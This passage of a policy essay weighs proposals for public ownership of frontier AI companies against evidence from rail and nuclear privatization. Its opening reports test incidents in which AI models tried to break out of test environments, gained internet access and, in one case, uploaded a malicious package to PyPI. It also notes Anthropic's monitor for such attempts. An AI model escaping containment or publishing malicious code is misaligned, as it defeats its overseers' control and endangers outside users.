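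One advantage of rapid change is that developers can correct software much faster than a railway can replace its track. After the incidents, Anthropic built an automatic monitor that detects when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. At Hatfield, by contrast, the replacement rail lay uninstalled beside the track for almost six months.

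A failure in an AI model can also spread faster and further than one on a railway or in a reactor. A broken rail endangers the trains that cross it, and a reactor accident starts at one site, though its radiation may travel a long way. Every copy of an AI model has the same weaknesses, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. In one of the summer's tests, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers around the world download code. Such an upload can put people at risk even if they are not Anthropic's customers.

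Misuse of AI has no close counterpart in the earlier cases. Conner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which distinguishes malfunctions from misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks. Railway and reactor owners mainly have to stop their own equipment from failing, but an AI company also has to stop customers from using a working product to harm others. The June withdrawal was about that danger. Studies of track maintenance and reactor shutdowns offer some guidance on malfunctions but very little on misuse.

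## Testing what the evidence says about who should own frontier AI

In 2026 a US senator, the president, an AI company and several commentators proposed that the US government own part or all of frontier AI companies. Safety was one reason, along with sharing the profits and limiting the power of a few owners.

### Proposals for public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies if investors give up on them. They argue that the companies may never earn a steady profit, because frontier models are expensive to train and newer ones overtake them within months. The government would split each company in two. An organization like a national laboratory would develop the models under the supervision of Congress,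 and something like a public utility would run the computers. In October, Anthropic had large cash reserves and was nowhere near losing its investors' support.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes partial public ownership before any failure occurs. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of half the shares of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. The shares would go into a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, which would pay out 5% of its value each year, enough to give every American more than $1,000.

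A seven-member commission, including one expert in AI safety, would manage the fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from the senator's office, says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public, and that Americans must be able to slow AI down. With half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

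Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that it had no other official sponsors. But President Trump has also proposed a government stake in AI companies, without saying how large it should be or how the government would use it.

OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports small stakes like this if the government cannot use them to direct the company. A separate fund would hold the shares, with limited or no voting rights, and the company would remain subject to safety rules and lawsuits.

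The free-market R Street Institute opposes even a small government stake, and sets out its general case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a later article, it blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's stake in Deutsche Telekom, and a costly delay to the Airbus A380 on political interference. It also cites Renault, where the French government temporarily raised its stake from 15% to almost 20% in 2015 and used it to defeat the board on voting rights.

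These cases concern business performance rather than safety, and R Street chose them to support its argument. Renault is good evidence that a minority shareholder can exert real control, but someone who wants the government to have the power to delay a dangerous model could cite the same case in favour of a government stake. R Street also complains that state ownership makes companies slower and less willing to take risks, which people worried about an AI race might welcome.

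The government can also gain control without owning AI companies. Some AI policy researchers have called this "soft nationalization" since 2024. They expect officials to tighten control gradually, for example through reporting duties and limits on customers, and to take over a company only as a last resort. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that the United States is already moving this way. It lists four events that could lead to tighter control or a takeover: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, an advance that officials discover too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

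The most recent call for full public ownership seems to be *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), by the journalist Spencer Ackerman. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich owners should not control it.

### Evidence about the opposite change

All these proposals would move private companies towards the state, while most of the evidence concerns moves away from it. The results cannot simply be reversed, because reorganizing a company may be harmful in either direction. Suppose that safety has the value *p* under a private owner and *s* under a state owner, and that any change of owner costs *d* through disruption. Then

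*effect of privatization = (p − s) − d*

*effect of nationalization = (s − p) − d*

If a study finds that privatization made no difference to safety, *p − s* must equal *d*, and nationalization would lower safety by 2*d*. The finding implies that nationalization would also make no difference only if disruption does not reduce safety. Disruption may fade with time, but the NRC's 2001 study found that American airlines and railways were still adjusting more than 20 years after deregulation.

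The main case of a move towards state ownership is Britain's rail track after Railtrack. Because Railtrack had also failed financially, the case is a reasonable precedent for Schneier and Sanders's plan but a poor one for taking half the shares of a healthy company.

Researchers have barely begun to apply this history to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from May 2025, listed a review of past nationalizations and their relevance to AI as work still to be done. Nobody seems to have published any of the following three arguments in full. Any step from railways or reactors to AI that has no named author is a new, untested inference.

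### Would a state AI project be safer than a company?

Someone who favours public ownership could cite the Hatfield rail crash, where private companies neglected safety work that was hard to check. Much AI safety work is also hard to check, so they could argue that a state project would be safer.

| Premise | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Railtrack and its contractor neglected work that was hard to check | Supported |
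| They neglected it because they were private | Weakly supported |
| State owners do such work reliably | Contradicted |
| Much AI safety work is also hard to check | Plausible, but railways cannot show it |
| A state AI project would do this work better than a company | Untested |

The argument is weakest in explaining what caused the neglect, because most of the contracts behind it were signed before investors owned Railtrack. State and non-profit owners have made similar mistakes. Network Rail's own staff missed an inspection before the Grayrigg derailment, and workers at the state-owned BNFL falsified safety data. These cases show that a new owner may inherit the same problem, but they do not prove that state owners are worse.

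AI incidents such as the false police tip, which Anthropic was slow to discover, give some support to the premise that safety work is hard to check. But no state runs a frontier project that could be compared with the companies. The public AI labs that Schneier and Sanders point to in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore don't make the most capable models.

Supporters of a state project have a better argument, which does not depend on Hatfield. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies are racing each other, and that a single project led by the United States and its allies, with several decision-makers, would probably be safer. Railtrack had no rival on its network, so its record is not evidence of how racing affects safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that the private sector may be unable to make very powerful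 AI safe. Its proposals draw on interviews with experts, not on the record of state-owned industries.

Defenders of private companies can reply that states race too, as the first of these papers acknowledges, and may take shortcuts on safety. A government that owned the only frontier project would also have to regulate itself. Konisky and Teodoro found that American public bodies broke environmental rules more often than similar private firms, which is a reason to worry about self-regulation.

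### Does lost income keep private companies safe?

The opposite argument is that the public can trust private AI companies that have a lot of income at stake, because merchant generators that ran American reactors lost money whenever a plant stopped, and their safety record did not get worse.

| Premise | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Merchant generators ran reactors at least as safely as utilities did | Supported for minor events, unknown for disasters |
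| The threat of lost income was the reason | Plausible but untested |
| They would have been as careful without a strict regulator | Untested, and Hausman doubts it |
| A safety failure costs an AI company income in the same way | Contradicted for some failures |
| Private companies are therefore safer than state ones | Untested |

Hausman disagrees with Lei and Tsai about how much safety improved after the sales, if at all, but neither result suggests that it got worse. However, Hausman's explanation depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and no American regulator has that power over AI companies.

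The link between safety and income is also less reliable in AI. The June withdrawal interrupted Anthropic's sales, but its models' attacks on outside organizations did not.

More fundamentally, the reactor studies did not compare private owners with the state, since nearly all the sellers were already private. A state-owned AI company that depended on sales revenue would have much the same reason to avoid interruptions. The studies are therefore weak evidence against nationalization, even if Hausman is right about why safety improved.

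The best reply is that private owners often know which costs they can safely cut. The NRC's 2001 study cites research on airlines that went longer between engine overhauls after deregulation without more engine failures. American freight railways halved their workforce while increasing annual investment in track maintenance fivefold, and many aspects of safety improved. These examples are good reason not to assume every saving is dangerous. But regulators were inspecting both industries, and engine failures and bad track are expensive for the owner. An AI company gains much less from strengthening the barriers around an internal test.

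### Does strong regulation make ownership irrelevant?

A third position is that regulation matters more than ownership, so governments can leave ownership alone and concentrate on building a good regulator. The Cairo Review comes close to this when it argues that the main dispute is now about who has authority over a model's release, not who owns the company. It bases this on events in 2026 rather than older industries.

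| Premise | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Safety held up where governments kept or strengthened their rules | Supported |
| The rules and inspections were the reason | Likely but untested |
| A regulator can control every kind of owner equally well | Contradicted, though not strongly |
| AI companies have such a regulator | Contradicted as of December 2026 |

This argument has the most support of the three in the available evidence, but it still rests partly on a plausible guess, because the OECD report could not show that regulation kept safety from declining.

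Ownership can also affect how well a regulator works. Kalash warns that a state that owns part of an AI company may be less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. For example, if a safety order cut the value of Senator Sanders's $7 trillion fund by a tenth, the yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 per American. Politicians would then have a new reason to oppose the order. This would be true even if the fund could not vote its shares, because its payout would still depend on their price.

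The strongest objection comes from people who want public ownership because no regulator exists. If Congress will not create one, they can argue, shares would at least give the government a vote. But Congress would also have to pass Senator Sanders's bill, so its refusal to regulate is a poor reason to expect it to nationalize. A vote would also give the government only indirect influence over safety. A vote of Railtrack's shareholders, for example, is unlikely to have led to the replacement of the rail at Hatfield. Shareholders elect directors and approve large decisions, but they do not inspect test environments.

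*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to accept defence contracts, to take up most of the computing power needed to train frontier models. Such contracts could have much the same result as nationalization while leaving the companies private.

A new regulator would also take time to get right. According to the OECD report, none of the railway safety bodies Britain created in 1994 still existed in the same form by 2008. The case for leaving ownership unchanged is therefore weaker for AI than for reactors, where inspectors were already working before any were sold.

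### One company nationalized in two ways

How a government nationalizes a company may matter as much as whether it does. Suppose a hypothetical AI company trains its own models, tests them and sells access to them. The government could buy all the shares and keep the staff and managers together. Alternatively, it could divide the work among a state laboratory that owns and trains the models, private contractors that test them, and a separate operator that runs the data centres and serves customers.

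Evans's five risks of restructuring apply to both versions. The ratings below are judgements based on the railway and nuclear cases.

| Risk | Nationalized whole | Split three ways |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities | Low, unless ministers begin to overrule managers | High: each body may expect another to withdraw a faulty model |
| Lost information | Low while experienced staff stay | High: test results have to cross company boundaries |
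| Inexperienced entrants | Moderate: some new managers and replacements for staff who leave | High: the operator and some contractors may be new to the work |
| Changed working practices | Moderate: public-sector pay and purchasing rules | High: the same changes, plus the supervision of contractors |
| Lower safety spending | Depends on the public budget | Depends on the budget and on what contractors can save |

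Suppose a tester discovers that a model already on sale can break out of its restrictions. In the whole company, the tester can go to a manager who can withdraw it. In the split version, the contractor has to warn the laboratory, which has to persuade the operator to take the model offline. If each warning has a 90% chance of getting through in time, the chance that both do is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The operator loses income while the model is offline, so it has a reason to question the warning. Similarly, at Hatfield the contractor could recommend replacing a rail, but Railtrack had to agree to close the line.

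A company that is kept whole can still lose knowledge if its experts leave. Schneier and Sanders would bring the highest salaries into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied staff go elsewhere. At British Energy, inspectors found areas of work that depended on a single expert. If each specialist had a 30% chance of leaving, that would also be the chance of a one-specialist area losing all its expertise. With three specialists who decided independently, the chance would be about 3%. A government could reduce this risk by identifying areas that depend on one expert before the takeover and paying those experts to stay.

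A state owner could also struggle to pay for frontier AI. Schneier and Sanders put the whole research portfolio that Congress manages at $200 billion. Anthropic alone has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, although a failed company might be able to renegotiate. A state that inherited such bills could cut safety work for the same reason as a private owner in financial trouble.

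Schneier and Sanders's plan is closer to the split version because it separates the people who develop the models from those who run them. They do not discuss how the two organizations would share warnings or who could order a model offline. A small non-voting stake would raise almost none of the five risks, but it would give the government no direct control over safety.

Senator Sanders's bill would not break up a company that does only AI. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days of the bill becoming law. British Rail's break-up took about three years, and responsibility for the track was still unclear when a train derailed at Hatfield.
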